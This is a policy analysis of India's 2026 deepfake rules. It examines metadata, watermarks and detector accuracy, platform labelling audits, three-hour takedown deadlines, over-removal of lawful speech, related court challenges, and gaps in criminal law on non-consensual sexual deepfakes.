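Platforms also fail to read origin records that remain in a file. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes images from Meta's AI tool that Instagram recognised as AI-made but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had recorded the images' origin in a metadata field defined by IPTC, a standards body for the news media, and the other three apparently did not check that field. OpenAI and Google put the same information in C2PA records.

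India's rules could make this problem worse. They set no common format, so one platform may be unable to read a mark that another embeds. They don't require a signature either, and WITNESS argues that without one, nobody can tell whether someone has altered the metadata. The rules also set no limit on personal data in the record, and WITNESS fears that a government could make companies link identifiers to user accounts.

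### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal inside a picture or sound. People cannot see or hear it, but a matching detector can find it, according to *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Because the signal is part of the image, it can survive some copying that would destroy metadata.

OpenAI now embeds SynthID, Google's watermark, in material from its own tools, according to EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union. But Google's Gemini chatbot recognises only marks from Google's tools, and someone checking a ChatGPT image has to use OpenAI's website, according to *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) by Lead Stories, a fact-checking site. The site also found Gemini's answers inconsistent.

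Lead Stories notes that a watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered an item, but that its absence may only mean someone used a different tool. Openly available models that people run on their own computers may produce output with no watermark.

It is less certain how easily people can remove an existing watermark. Tattle (2025), an Indian group that builds tools against misinformation, told MeitY in its comments on the draft rules that removal was easy. EBU Spotlight says only that internet users have made tools that "claim to" remove SynthID.

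New laws abroad have begun to push companies to offer public detectors. California's requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as new transparency duties in the European Union. The news site Indicator and WITNESS then examined 13 companies whose tools make AI images, video or sound. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

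That test was close to the easiest possible, since each company knew what mark it had added. A platform in India has to recognise the output of every generator its users might choose.

### Detectors

A detector, in the narrower sense, is a program that learns from many examples to separate real files from fake ones. It looks for faint patterns that generators leave, such as irregularities around a swapped face. This is the only one of the three methods that needs no cooperation from the generator's maker. It can miss fakes from a new generator, which may leave different patterns from those in the examples.

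Shykula and colleagues, whose volunteers caught only about half of the newest fake videos, also tested nine published detectors on the same collection. They scored each by AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50.

| Detector | AUROC on older kinds of face fakes | AUROC on videos from seven recent generators |
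|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 49.8 |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 63.1 |
| GenD-PE | 89.9 | 69.7 |
| Effort | 78.7 | 44.0 |

All nine detectors scored 18 to 45 points lower on the new videos. These drops are averages, and scores varied widely between generators. PwTF-DVD scored 92.9 on videos that Wan 2.2 made from text alone, but only 26.7 on videos from Google's Veo 3.1. A score that far below 50 means the detector usually rated genuine videos as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes.

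All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces from 2019, so their scores partly reflected old training data. Shykula and colleagues checked this by retraining GenD-PE on videos from one recent generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score rose from 66.5 to 96.8 on X's Grok Imagine and from 76.6 to 95.6 on Veo 3.1, but fell slightly, from 71.0 to 69.9, on another commercial generator, Kling 3.0. When they retrained it on videos from LTX 2.3 instead, its average score across all the generators fell.

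So a company that keeps retraining its detector can get much better results than those in the table, but it cannot be sure which generators' output the new version will recognise. Large platforms have more data than university researchers, and their private detectors may be considerably better, but there is little public evidence on whether they are.

Software and people also miss different fakes. Volunteers caught a quarter of the videos that LTX 2.3 made from a real opening frame, while three of the detectors scored between 79.5 and 83.8 on them. The volunteers caught about three-quarters of the fakes made with Grok Imagine, but most detectors scored below 50 on those. A platform that used both software and people would probably catch more fakes than one that used either alone, though Shykula and colleagues did not test a combination.

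#### Fakes from social media

Deepfakes that circulate online are harder to test than laboratory ones, because researchers often don't know which tool made them. One test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used deepfakes that people had shared on social media that year. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on this material and that open-source detectors lost roughly half of their usual AUROC. With a loss that large, a detector that normally scores close to 100 would do no better than chance.

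*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports a similar fall of 45% to 50% for some kinds of media, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that commercial products did markedly worse than their sellers advertised. All three sources describe the same experiment, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

Other tests do support it. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes one in which leading detectors' accuracy fell towards chance on AI images that had already deceived people, and another in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. The second result matters for ordinary users because a video can lose quality each time someone forwards it, even if nobody is trying to fool a detector. WITNESS, which runs a service that helps check suspected deepfakes, also reports that detectors give inconsistent results across file types and contexts.

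It is unclear how well detectors work on Indian languages and faces. ADM+S says important collections of training images contain too few people from some cultures, but does not name those cultures. Shykula and colleagues used silent videos and broke down their results by generator and setting, not by the speaker's ethnicity. A platform that relies on a foreign detector should therefore test it on Tamil speech or Assamese faces before assuming that its advertised accuracy applies to them.

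The rules also cover more than faces. Some detectors now do reasonably well on wholly generated scenes, so Tattle's statement to MeitY that image and video detectors could find only manipulated facial features is too broad for 2026. But a detector trained on faces may still miss an invented riot or bridge collapse.

### One million uploads

Even a fairly accurate detector makes many mistakes when most uploads are genuine. Suppose a platform receives one million uploads, of which 10,000 (1%) are deepfakes. If its detector catches 90% of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine uploads, it will flag 9,000 deepfakes and 49,500 genuine uploads.

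The detector flags 9,000 deepfakes and misses 1,000. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 genuine uploads, which is 49,500. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common deepfakes are and how often the detector raises a false alarm:

| Deepfakes among uploads | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Deepfakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Flags that are correct |
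|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |

A platform can reduce false alarms by making the detector flag only the most suspicious items, but the detector will then miss more deepfakes. The second row is therefore hard to achieve, because it combines a tenfold cut in false alarms with no increase in missed deepfakes.

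The 90% in this example is high for new videos. Shykula and colleagues report that GenD-PE, the best detector in their main comparison, misses 35.9% of the fakes when set to wrongly flag 35.9% of the genuine videos. At that setting, it would flag 6,410 of the 10,000 deepfakes and about 355,000 genuine uploads, so fewer than 2 in 100 flags would be correct.

Human reviewers could sort the flags, but checking the 58,500 in the first example would take 975 hours at one minute each. By the government's estimate, Meta's Indian users make a million uploads about every 14 minutes.

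These numbers are a reason not to base a decision on a detector alone, but they are a weaker objection to using one to choose what to examine next. A platform could first look for signed metadata and watermarks, which seldom appear on genuine material by accident, and then combine the detector's score with other evidence, such as a new account that is advertising an investment. The rules allow this, since platforms are expected to consider a file's source and format and do not have to use automated tools. Wrongly labelling real footage of police violence could discredit it, which is a more serious harm than the nuisance of a wrong label on a holiday video.

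### How often platforms label AI content

Reading marks that other companies have added should be much easier than detecting unmarked fakes. In October 2025, Indicator first audited whether platforms read these marks, publishing 516 test posts over three weeks. Five large platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content.

For the second test, in March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, the highest share, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

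Whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it. Some failures began with the tool. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to its AI tool's output, although it sits on the steering committee of the C2PA standard.

Indicator's audit did not test compliance with India's rules, which also require platforms to ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated. Honest answers would raise these percentages. But the audit used well-known tools whose makers had promised to mark their output, so platforms would probably do worse on fakes from tools that add no marks.

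*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a smaller audit published by AI Forensics in 2025, examined AI content that other people had posted. It found 13 posts with AI imagery among Instagram's top search results, and three of them had labels. On TikTok, the uploader's disclosure was often buried in a long list of hashtags. Such a disclosure would probably not satisfy India's requirement of a prominent label, even though a simple count might include the video as labelled.

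There is less evidence from India, but it supports the same conclusion. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) reports that its fact-checkers found at least 19 AI-made visuals about state elections between January and April 2026 that neither the uploader nor the platform had labelled. One showed the chief minister of Assam shooting at framed photographs of men in skullcaps. His party's state branch shared it in February and deleted it after an outcry.

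This was a search for examples, so it doesn't measure the rate of compliance, and some of the posts may predate the rules. But official accounts of three major parties had shared several of them after the Election Commission had asked parties to label synthetic content. The parties presumably knew how their own campaign videos were made. Better detectors would have caught some of these posts, but so would honest declarations of whether the content was synthetic.

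By August, government officials were asking Meta why unlabelled AI videos stayed visible and why harmful ones reappeared after someone had flagged them, according to Telangana Today's *Govt holds technical talks with Meta over deepfakes, harmful AI content* (2026). Government sources said Meta had admitted to "serious issues" and described solutions it could deploy. Stopping flagged videos from reappearing should be the easier problem to fix, at least for exact copies.

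### What labels do to belief

Even if platforms labelled every deepfake, many viewers would probably still believe what they saw. In the British experiment with a fictional vegan influencer, more than half did despite a warning.

Labels may also damage trust in genuine material. The Quint cites a study from Georgia Tech, an American university, which found that even the suggestion of AI-generated content can reduce trust in accurate media. Players in the voice-detection game also recognised real speech less often in 2026 than in 2021. Neither study tested India's labels, but both findings are reasons to worry about false alarms. A viewer who sees "AI-generated" on a video she knows to be real may start to doubt other labels or other real videos.

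Missing labels can mislead in the opposite way, because some people who are used to seeing labels on AI content will take an unlabelled picture to be genuine. In March, 90 of Indicator's 105 AI images had no label on Instagram, so these people would have mistaken them for genuine pictures. Patchy labelling could therefore make unlabelled fakes more convincing, though experiments would be needed to show how often viewers reason this way.

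Viewers also learn little from a label about what AI did. The Quint complains that Meta's labels do not show how much of an item is AI-made. Wording such as "AI-generated voice, translated from Hindi" would help viewers more, and the rules already let platforms use it.

### India's own detectors

The government is paying for Indian alternatives through the IndiaAI Mission, its main programme for AI research and infrastructure. In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) listed three deepfake projects among its latest selections:

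- **Saakshya**, from the engineering institutes IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, uses several AI programs that work together and look up outside information.
- **AI Vishleshak**, from IIT Mandi and the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh, covers faked audio and video as well as forged handwritten signatures. Its goals include explaining its findings and coping with unfamiliar kinds of material.
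- **A real-time voice detector**, from IIT Kharagpur, could be useful against fraud by telephone.

The aims are well chosen because AI Vishleshak is meant to address the main weakness in Shykula and colleagues' tests, and a voice detector would deal with scams that never reach fact-checkers. It is unclear how accurate any of the three is or whether any platform has used them.

Officials have sometimes made the programme sound larger than it is. In July 2026 Jitin Prasada, MeitY's junior minister, told Parliament that the government had approved 13 responsible-AI projects for deepfake detection, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). That figure probably covers all responsible-AI projects. The 2025 list also includes a study of gender bias in farming chatbots. In March a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described eight projects on subjects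 such as bias and privacy, and reported that others on watermarking and deepfake detection were still being evaluated.

The Ministry of Communications has a separate tool for detecting deepfakes in images, audio and video. *DeepFake Detection System*, a ministry document, credits the tool with "high accuracy", but that means little without the false-alarm rate and the names of the generators in the test. The tool can also produce deepfakes, which could help its developers retrain it as new generators appear.

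Police laboratories may benefit from these tools before platforms do. A forensic examiner can spend hours on one recording, and fakes will make up a much larger share of the files in a fraud investigation than of the videos on Instagram. The same detector would therefore be right far more often in the laboratory when it flags a file as fake.

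## Do the short deadlines put lawful speech at risk?

The short deadlines probably put lawful speech at risk, because a platform with three hours to judge an official notice has good reason to simply obey it. Since February 2026, users in India have lost access to political cartoons, court reporting and footage of protests. But many of those losses may be due to what officials chose to target and to software that removes copies, and it is unclear how much the deadline contributed.

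### The argument

Suppose a platform receives a police notice at 22:00 on a Saturday that cites defamation law and demands the removal of a comedian's video mocking a minister. The video is in Kannada, a language of southern India. To judge the notice properly before the 01:00 deadline, someone at the platform has to understand Kannada, recognise the joke, check what the minister really said and consult a lawyer.

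The platform also has little to gain by resisting. If the video earns it 10 rupees in advertising and a lawsuit would cost it 1 million rupees, keeping the video makes commercial sense only if the risk of that lawsuit is below 1 in 100,000. If it removes the video, it loses 10 rupees and some goodwill.

These figures are invented, but they show that platforms also had an incentive to remove content under the old 36-hour limit. The longer limit gave their lawyers a chance to establish that a notice was weak and that refusing it carried little risk. With only three hours, the lawyers will more often have to guess.

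The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected to the deadlines as soon as MeitY published the amendment. "These impossibly short timelines eliminate any meaningful human review," it wrote, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026). Supreme Court Observer's *Tick, tock, takedown* lists parody of public figures, remixed news and election commentary as content that could become too risky to host. It also reports warnings from industry observers that platforms will favour removing content over assessing it.

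Short deadlines are especially hard on small companies, few of which can keep lawyers on call all night. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* (2026) accepts that faster removal may prevent irreversible harm, but warns of opaque censorship and higher barriers for smaller platforms. In March, the technology policy news site MediaNama (2026) filed a freedom-of-information request asking whether MeitY had consulted anyone about the three-hour rule, which was not in the public draft.

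### The government's reply

MeitY's S Krishnan defended the amendment as "not an assertion of regulatory excess, but a reaffirmation of democratic stewardship", Supreme Court Observer reported. The government also argues that harm spreads within hours, that only senior officers can send notices, and that platforms have the tools to comply.

The case for fast removal is strongest for intimate images, because a woman's humiliation grows with every hour that a sexual deepfake of her stays online, and wrongly removing such an image seldom suppresses political speech. The case is much weaker for an old post that defames a company, but the three-hour limit applies to both.

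The two-hour limit for complaints could also threaten satire, because it covers impersonation. A politician can complain that a realistic parody impersonates him, and the platform then has even less time to decide, with no official's view on whether the parody is legal.

Requiring a senior officer to issue takedown orders is a safeguard only if platforms check the officer's rank. In August 2026 a police superintendent in the northern state of Haryana told Facebook to disable the page of Haryana 24 News Network. The police said that one of the company's directors was accused of extortion and was using the page to intimidate the victim. Facebook blocked the page in India, although a superintendent ranks below Deputy Inspector General, the minimum rank the rules require.

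On 5 October the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside and called it "sheer highhandedness and arbitrary exercise of power", according to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*. Mehta's *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'* reported that the court ordered the page restored within 24 hours. The state had argued that the superintendent held delegated powers, so the flaw may not have been obvious to Facebook. Still, it was one of the easiest flaws to check for, and doing so required no judgement about the page's content.

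In 2025, IFF doubted that limiting the power to senior officials would help. It argued that notices would multiply because they are simpler and faster than formal blocking orders and involve no hearing or independent review, according to Scroll's *Centre amends IT Rules*. The number of notices has since risen steeply.

The government has said that platforms can act within minutes and that official requests are a small share of everything they remove, according to SabrangIndia, which cites the newspaper Mint. ThePrint quoted a defence that compliance is "not something beyond their capability". These claims are plausible, but lawful speech could still be at risk if they are true. Platforms can use software to delete a video in seconds without knowing whether it is defamatory. They also remove so much spam that official requests could be a small share of the total even if many of those requests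 were wrong.

### What the Constitution permits

Article 19(1)(a) of India's Constitution gives citizens freedom of speech. Article 19(2) lets the state impose "reasonable restrictions" on it by law, but only on eight grounds:

- the sovereignty and integrity of India
- the security of the state
- friendly relations with foreign states
- public order
- decency or morality
- contempt of court
- defamation
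- incitement to an offence

Falsehood is not one of the eight grounds on which India's constitution allows the state to restrict speech. The state can restrict a sexual deepfake on grounds of decency, and a faked confession to bribery as defamation. A fake video of a politician dancing at a wedding may fit none of the eight grounds, even if everyone who sees it believes it.

The leading case on online speech is *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. The Court struck down section 66A of the IT Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages. It upheld section 69A, the government's formal blocking power. Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, explains that section 69A survived because its grounds were narrow and it had safeguards, including written orders with reasons and a chance for the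 speaker to be heard.

The Court also narrowed section 79(3)(b), which removes platforms' safe harbour if they ignore notice of unlawful content. It held that platforms had to remove content only if they received a court order or a government notification, and that either must relate to the grounds in Article 19(2). The judges thought it unreasonable to expect companies such as Google and Facebook to decide which of millions of complaints were legitimate.

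The Court accepted government notifications as well as court orders as a basis for removal. Supreme Court Observer therefore goes too far when it describes this framework as requiring judicial oversight before removal and suggests that the three-hour rule inverts it. Critics have a better argument about the permitted grounds. Rule 3(1)(d) names several subjects from Article 19(2), but it also covers anything "prohibited under any law", which could include laws unconnected to the article's eight grounds.

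A 2024 ruling by the Bombay High Court is closer to the dispute over deepfakes. In 2023 MeitY amended the IT Rules so that a government fact-check unit could identify content about the central government's business as "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that kept such content online risked losing their safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others sued. Two judges disagreed with each other in January 2024, and in September a third, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, decided against the government.

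Chandurkar found the wording vague and held that the state could not restrict speech merely because it was false or misleading. He also accepted that the threat to safe harbour would discourage lawful speech, which is essentially the over-removal argument. The ruling does not settle the present cases, however, because a notice under Rule 3(1)(d) must identify a law that the content breaks, whereas the fact-check unit only had to call the content false. The ruling could be more useful against the separate duty to block synthetic content that is "likely to deceive", which applies even without further harm.

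Judges also ask whether a restriction is proportionate. Supreme Court Observer cites *Puttaswamy* (2017), which requires the least intrusive means, and *Anuradha Bhasin* (2020), which held that internet restrictions must be temporary, proportionate and open to review. One deadline for all unlawful content is hard to defend as the least intrusive means, because MeitY could have limited it to urgent cases. The government could reply that the deadline only speeds up the removal of content that is already illegal. That is a sound reply when a notice is correct, but critics worry about incorrect notices.

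### X's challenge and the Supreme Court's pause

X has argued since 2025 that section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removals. It says the section only describes when a platform loses protection, and that officials who want to block something must use section 69A and follow its safeguards.

In September 2025 Justice M Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case. He held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on Article 19, which protects citizens, and that *Shreya Singhal* had dealt with an earlier set of rules. X appealed, and so did DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*.

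Kamra's new petition avoids the problem of nationality. He and Haresh Jagtiani, a senior lawyer, went to the Bombay High Court on 4 February 2026 (Mahajani, 2026, *Kunal Kamra And Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay HC*). Kamra claims that Rule 3(1)(d) and Sahyog duplicate section 69A without its safeguards and violate Article 19. According to LiveLaw, he also argues that the Constitution does not let the central government give blocking powers to the states. Winning on that point alone would have a large effect, because state authorities send most of the notices.

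None of these cases began as a challenge to the three-hour limit. Kamra and Jagtiani filed six days before MeitY announced it, so they were challenging the October 2025 version of the rule. But if a court ruled that officials have no power to send these notices, the deadline would apply only to court orders.

On 22 July the Supreme Court paused all four cases while it considered the central government's request to take them over. The government wants the court to decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). On 11 September the Bombay High Court postponed its two cases indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the transfer by early December. Officials can keep sending notices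 through the portal because the Supreme Court's order paused only the lawsuits.

Some judges want platforms to use Sahyog more. In August, X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the portal in a deepfake case, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In October, the Supreme Court said in a case about child abuse material that it expected "much more" from the portal than it could currently do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The judges evidently see a good use for Sahyog, but these cases don't show whether they will let the police use it against political speech.

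### Challenges to the February amendment

At least two petitions, both in the Delhi High Court, directly challenge the February 2026 amendment. They reportedly contest Rule 4(4), which requires large platforms to search for exact copies of removed content. Neither appears to challenge the three-hour limit.

| Petitioner | Court | Main target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and DigiPub | Karnataka High Court, on appeal | Sahyog and notices under section 79(3)(b) | Paused since 22 July |
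| Kamra and Jagtiani | Bombay High Court | Sahyog and the October 2025 version of Rule 3(1)(d) | Postponed indefinitely |
| LiveLaw | Delhi High Court | Rule 4(4) | Court asked for replies on 19 November |
| Manu Jain, Indian Youth Congress | Delhi High Court | Rule 4(4) | Next hearing on 18 January 2027 |

LiveLaw, a legal news site, sued after Instagram restricted two of its short videos about Supreme Court proceedings. It wants the court to have them restored (LiveLaw, 2026). Accurate court reporting is one of the clearest examples of lawful speech, so this case may test the rule better than a dispute over satire would.

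Manu Jain runs social media for the youth wing of the Congress party, the main opposition. His petition concerns posts that Meta made "unavailable in India" between 29 September and 23 November. Jha reports in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* that they included birthday wishes, a wedding invitation and material about a lecture at the University of Chicago. Jain claims that the posts had only the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, in common, and that Meta's system used these as keywords.

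Meta opposed the petition on 3 December. Its lawyer, Arvind Datar, argued that Jain should first have used the complaints process in the IT Rules, and that his challenge to the law was a matter between him and the government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). The Punjab and Haryana High Court had rejected a similar argument about the complaints process in October, because the police had never given the news network a copy of the notice. Jain says his party received no copy either, and that Meta's messages about its posts disclosed no order or reason, without which a user can hardly contest the accusation.

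No court appears to have suspended the three-hour limit or Rule 4(4) in the meantime. The delay matters to Congress because several states hold elections in early 2027. If Jain wins after the vote, the court can restore the posts, but too late for them to reach voters during the campaign.

### Removals since February

Critics can now cite actual cases. *Can State Take Down Your Post Without Hearing?* (Unnikrishnan, 2026) reports that Facebook blocked the page of Molitics, a digital news platform, throughout India on 29 March, and that Molitics went to the Delhi High Court. Sinha reports that Instagram restricted the account of Satish Acharya, a well-known political cartoonist, from September to October. In November, Instagram withheld posts about a memoir by Sonia Gandhi, a former president of the Congress party.

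The largest group of cases concerns the Cockroach Janata Party, a satirical youth movement that began on Instagram and led national protests over a leaked exam paper. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports that Instagram temporarily blocked the party's account in India after a protest on 20 July, citing only a "legal request". On 11 October, a day after another protest, Instagram restricted a video of police trying to detain a woman who was clinging to a pole. The video had over 11 million views, according to Iyer. By mid-October, the Software Freedom Law Center, an Indian digital rights group, had documented over 200 removed posts connected with the protests.

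This is good evidence that Instagram has restricted political speech that appears to be lawful, but weaker evidence that the short deadline was the cause. If an official asked Meta to remove the protest video because it embarrassed the police, the main fault lay in the request, and Meta might have complied just as readily if it had had 36 hours. Some requests may also have been made under section 69A, which has its own procedure.

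The deadline is even less likely to explain the blocking of the Youth Congress posts. Meta blocked some of them months after publication, and in each message to users it blamed an automated system. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta's restrictions rose to 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Meta says this was because software was finding "100% identical copies", not because legal requests had increased. It has called the work an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining, Sinha reports.

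Meta's explanation is plausible for the total. Meta also restricts content automatically in Indonesia, where it restricted 20.6 million items in the same period and attributed over 20 million of them to gambling. The two countries accounted for about 96% of the items that Meta restricted under local laws worldwide. Google received formal requests covering more than 65,000 items in India during those six months, a record but far below Meta's figure.

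Exact matching explains the Youth Congress posts less well. It could catch a birthday greeting that reused a popular photograph of Gandhi from a post an official had ordered removed, but it is harder to see how it would catch party workers' own photographs with him. Meta restored the Chicago post on the day it was blocked, which suggests it recognised a mistake. Jain's keyword theory would explain all the posts, but he has seen only Meta's messages, not its software. Matching by resemblance could produce a similar pattern even if nobody had targeted Gandhi.

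Rule 4(4) requires "appropriate human oversight" and regular reviews of the tools for accuracy and bias. If Meta has done these reviews, the results would help the court. The Youth Congress accuses Meta of serving the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), while Meta says it is neutral. A list of Congress posts alone cannot show who is right, so a comparison with BJP posts would also help.

If a platform wrongly removes a video within its three-hour deadline, the automated search can also spread that mistake to every copy, including those people posted to criticise or debunk the original. Under the old system, a mistaken notice about one video usually removed only that video. Vengattil and Kalra quote IFF's objection to "censorship by automation".

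Officials can also put pressure on platforms without issuing a takedown notice. Iyer reports that on the day of the October protest, MeitY asked Meta to review whether its recommendation algorithms gave users "disproportionate exposure" to a limited set of narratives. A protester whose videos suddenly lose viewers may therefore suspect censorship even if the videos are still up.

### Evidence from other deadlines

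An Indian experiment suggests that platforms removed too much even with 36 hours to act. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, a study for the Centre for Internet and Society, Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven online companies under the IT rules of 2011. Six removed more than the complaints justified. The sample was small, and private complaints like Dara's have had less legal force since *Shreya Singhal*. But the result fits the incentive described above, and an official notice is probably harder to refuse than a private complaint.

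European evidence is less direct. In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a research group, examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube pages in France, Germany and Sweden, and judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal. German law then required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours. The share was also above 90% in Sweden, which had no comparable deadline, so the German law cannot fully explain the high share. Platforms and page owners delete many legal comments because they are rude or spam.

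In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a provision that gave websites one hour to remove terrorist or child abuse material after an official request, partly because a website could not get a judge's decision in that time. In practice, India's three hours are also too short for that. The European Union nevertheless adopted a one-hour limit for terrorist content the following year, so a very short deadline can survive in a democracy with strong courts. But such a deadline is easier to justify for one narrow category of dangerous material than for all illegal content.

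### Why the orders matter

A platform might remove a cartoon because of a bad order, a matching error or a hurried decision to obey. Only the last is over-removal caused by the deadline. The cartoonist can't tell which happened, because the cartoonist sees the same message about a "legal request" in each case. A researcher would need the notice, the law it cites, the times of receipt and removal, and any objection from the platform to identify the cause.

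Without those records, nobody can calculate an error rate either. The 200 protest posts are only the ones that users noticed and reported, so they are a minimum for one movement during a few months. Dividing them by all the links that authorities flagged would give a tiny percentage, which would not be an error rate because nobody has checked the other links. Those may be mostly fraud and child abuse material, as the government says, or they may include thousands more cartoons.

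Comparing how often platforms objected to notices before and after 20 February would be the fairest test of the deadline. If objections fell from, say, one notice in ten to one in a hundred, although the notices were no better, the critics would be right about the deadline's effect. The platforms and the Home Ministry should have the records for this comparison. The Delhi High Court may see some of those records first, if it asks Meta which earlier item each of the LiveLaw and Youth Congress posts supposedly matched.

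## What could a new law add to the present rules?

The most useful change would be to make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person shown. Indian law mostly punishes people who publish such images, and MeitY cannot create a new crime by amending the IT Rules. Parliament could also give everyone a right over their own likeness, and put duties on companies that supply deepfake tools but don't host users' content. Other countries have tried or proposed all of these measures, but most of their laws are too new for there to be much evidence of how well they work.

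### What a victim can use now

A victim in India can complain to the platform, go to the police or sue. The police have several offences to choose from, but none mentions deepfakes, and each fits some cases badly.

| Offence | What it punishes | Difficulty with deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft (IT Act, section 66C) | Dishonest use of a password, signature or other "unique identification feature" | A court must accept that a face or voice is such a feature |
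| Cheating by impersonation (section 66D) | Using a computer to pose as someone and cheat | The swindler must have cheated somebody |
| Violation of privacy (section 66E) | Capturing or publishing an image of someone's private parts without consent | The body in a deepfake usually belongs to someone else |
| Obscene or sexually explicit material (sections 67 and 67A) | Publishing or transmitting it | Making it is not enough |
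| Forgery (criminal code) | Making a false electronic record to cause harm or commit fraud | The prosecution must prove what the maker intended or knew |
| Defamation (criminal code) | Publishing a claim that harms someone's reputation | An openly labelled fake may make no claim |

Of the existing offences, forgery comes closest to punishing the making of a deepfake, because it can be committed before anyone else sees the result. Delhi police used it in the Rashmika Mandanna case. But police said the man who made that video wanted followers, so a defence lawyer could argue that he did not intend to harm her. Children are better protected, because Section 67B of the IT Act already punishes people who create sexual images of them. An offence of making deepfakes would extend to adults a principle that Parliament has accepted for children.

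India's data protection law has large exceptions that could exclude many deepfakes. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, does not apply to an individual who uses data for personal or domestic purposes, or to data that people have made public themselves. Many deepfakes start from a public profile picture, which could fall under the second exception. The Act is also not fully in operation. In August 2026, IAPP described its provisions on children as still moving towards implementation.

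A court can do more than the police or the platforms, because a judge can deal with the uploader, the website, the search engine and the government in one order. Two YouTubers obtained such an order in January 2026. Around October 2025, one of them had discovered that someone had put her face and body into pornographic videos, which then spread across several websites. The pair complained to Google, but the material stayed up, according to the Delhi High Court's *X And Anr vs John Doe And Ors* (2026). On 13 January Justice Vikas Mahajan found an apparent breach of their right to privacy and made an interim order:

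- Forty-one defendants, mostly unknown uploaders and pornographic websites, had to stop sharing the images and take them down.
- Three companies, including Google, had to remove the listed links from their platforms and disclose what they knew about the uploaders.
- Google had to drop specified links from its search results.
- MeitY had to block the listed websites.
- The YouTubers could report new copies directly to the companies, which had to act on them or ask for clarification.

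One of the three companies removed its copies before the hearing, after receiving advance notice of the suit. A credible threat of a court order therefore worked where a complaint to another company had failed. The last item in the order spares the victim a new hearing for each copy. It is unclear how many of the pornographic sites obeyed the order.

The order still came about three months after the discovery of the images, and the YouTubers needed lawyers and a list of web addresses to get it. The woman complained to Google before the current two-hour limit for intimate images took effect, so a victim today should have a better chance of avoiding court.

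Even a cabinet minister can struggle to enforce a court order. On 5 August 2026 the Bombay High Court told platforms to remove deepfakes and abusive posts that linked Nitin Gadkari, the transport minister, and his family to alleged wrongdoing over ethanol-blended petrol. Meta and Google agreed to take down the posts he had listed (Joshi, *Bombay High Court orders takedown of deepfakes*). On 2 September the court repeated its order and directed X to comply (Benwal, 2026, *Nitin Gadkari E20 Deepfakes*). The law already requires platforms to obey a court order within three hours, so a new law that only added another deadline would not have helped him much, but a daily fine for delay might have.

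### An offence of making a deepfake

Suppose a man uses an app to make a sexual deepfake of a colleague, and she finds it on his phone before he sends it to anyone. Sections 67 and 67A do not apply because he has published nothing, and the privacy offence may not apply because the body is not hers. Unless the police can prove that he intended to harm her, he may have committed no crime.

England and Wales closed this gap on 6 February 2026, when a section of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The section makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares the image. Sharing such images was already a crime.

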